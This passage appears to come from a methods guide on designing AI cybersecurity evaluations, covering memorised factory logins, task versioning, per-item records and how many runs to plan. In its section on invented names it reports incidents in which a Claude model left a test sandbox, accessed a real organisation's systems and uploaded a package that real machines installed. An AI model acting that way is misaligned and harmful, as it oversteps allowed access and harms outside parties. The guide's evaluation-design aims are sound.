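Stating the login in the prompt is the best choice for the administration task because a model then doesn't need to recall or search for anything before starting the work. A small drawback is that the prompt reveals that the device needs a login, but discovering this was never part of the skill being measured.

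Placing the login in a document makes the task more natural but adds a second skill, searching, whereas Black and colleagues advise measuring one capability at a time. A model that remembers the factory login could also still skip the search. The pass rate of 0.70 would therefore reflect recall, searching and administration together. If the author also changed the login to a random one and wrote it in the document, every model would have to search, and the expected pass rate would fall to 0.58. This combination is the right remedy if the task is meant to test document search.

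The administration task is impossible if the login is random and the solver has no way to find it, so such a login is useful there only as an experimental condition. When a task uses random values, the software should generate new ones each time the environment starts, as CVE-Bench's now does, and the reference solution should obtain them the way a solver would.

If a test of hacking ability is meant to count knowledge of factory logins, evaluators can keep the login and label the item as dependent on recall. This takes the least work of the remedies and is the only one that preserves old scores. But a label doesn't show how much recall contributes, so evaluators should report labelled items separately and measure recall for each model.

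Any other remedy creates a new test. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the policy for a public collection of more than 200 tasks, requires a new version number when a change could affect whether results are comparable. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that without version numbers, readers may credit a model with an improvement that came from a change in the test. For example, stating the login would raise the device score from 0.60 to 0.72 without any change in the model.

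To connect old and new scores, evaluators can run the same models on both versions. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agents after repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0. The ranking barely changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.958), but individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved by up to three places. The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Evaluators therefore can't convert old scores by adding a fixed number of points. Stating a login in a task would also help some models much more than others.

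### When an invented name is real

Authors who replace facts often have to invent companies, websites and software packages as well as passwords. An invented name may already belong to someone, or someone may claim it later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

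In one of these cases, the test's invented domain name matched a real one, and nobody had noticed. In another, an invented company's instructions for new developers included installing a Python package that did not exist. The model created a package with that name and uploaded it to the public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real machines installed it.

Checking whether a name is already in use would have caught the domain but not the package, whose name was free for the model to take. Authors should instead use names that nobody else can register. Internet standards reserve some for this purpose, including all domains ending in ".test" or ".example". A model may recognise such an address as a sign that it is being tested, so a domain the evaluator has registered may work better in a realistic task. For packages, the evaluator can register a harmless placeholder.

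A random device password carries no such risk, but a handover note that mentions an invented update server does. The evaluator should choose the server's name carefully even if the sandbox has no internet access, because the isolation may fail.

### A record for one item

METR already asks authors for much of the information a reader would need. METR's *Specification* suggests describing the resources available to the agent, the steps required, the likely bottlenecks and the scoring. METR's *Documentation* adds the tester's progress log and review. A short record for each memorised fact could accompany these documents. Here is one for the device administration task, with invented details and results.

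| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Target capability | Finding and reading the correct setting on the device |
| Fact needed | Factory username and password (prerequisite) |
| Source | Public manual; absent from the prompt and sandbox |
| Recall, plain question | 12 of 20 answers correct |
| Recall, device's login text | 15 of 20 |
| Recall, passage from the manual | 19 of 20 |
| Score in the original task | 60 of 100 runs (95% interval 0.50–0.69) |
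| Score with the login supplied | 72 of 100 runs (0.63–0.80) |
| Score with the login replaced | 18 of 100 runs (0.12–0.27) |
| Machine image | Release 4.2, built 3 March 2026, with the file's checksum |
| Model and harness | Model A, version of 1 May 2026; limit of 30 messages; no internet |
| Remedy | Login stated in the prompt from task version 2 |

The checksum, a short code computed from the image's contents, is included because a supplier can change an image without changing its name. Buchanan and colleagues similarly recommend identifying each task in a benchmark release by such a code and keeping a public record of changes.

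The record contains two independent estimates of recall, and they are close. The model produced the login in 75% of its answers to the device's login text, and the three pass rates imply a recall rate of 78%. If the model had answered correctly nearly every time but the pass rates had implied a recall rate of 20%, the evaluator would need to find out why. For example, the model might know the password but decline to try it on a device.

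The recall rates and scores apply only to the model version and machine listed, so evaluators need to measure them again when either changes. The fact and its source usually stay the same, which makes later records quicker to complete.

Black and colleagues also require authors to include a "canary", a unique string that helps reveal whether the test's files have entered a model's training data. The canary helps with this kind of contamination, but not when a model has memorised a login.

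### How many runs to plan

An evaluator who replaces the login may see no passes at all and conclude that the task is impossible without the original one. How strong that conclusion is depends on the number of runs. If the true pass rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

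(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The approximation is crude for small numbers, but the exact formula is easy to use. With zero passes, the upper bound is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten, just under 10% after 30, and 3% after 100. Bercovich recommends running agents in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. Five runs may well be enough to spot a refused password, but far too few to show that a model almost never gets past it.

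More runs can't reveal what caused the failures. On the unconfigured machine described earlier, 30 runs would all fail whatever the model remembers, so the evaluator should first check that the reference solution works with the new login.

Comparing two conditions may take far more runs, depending on the size of the difference. With the invented pass rates, about a dozen runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a supplied login (0.72) and a replaced one (0.18) at the usual 5% significance level. Having the same chance of detecting the difference between the original task (0.60) and the supplied login (0.72) takes about 240 runs in each. An evaluator can therefore show that the login matters with fairly few runs, but needs many more to measure how much its absence lowers the original score.

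Thirty runs in each of the three conditions come to 90 per item, or 3,600 for one model on a suite of 40 items. Few evaluators could do this many runs for every model, but most items won't need them. Listing the facts requires no runs, and asking for the login 60 times requires only short replies. The evaluator can save the full comparison for items whose reference solution uses a fact that the solver cannot learn during the task, or could recall instead of using the target capability.
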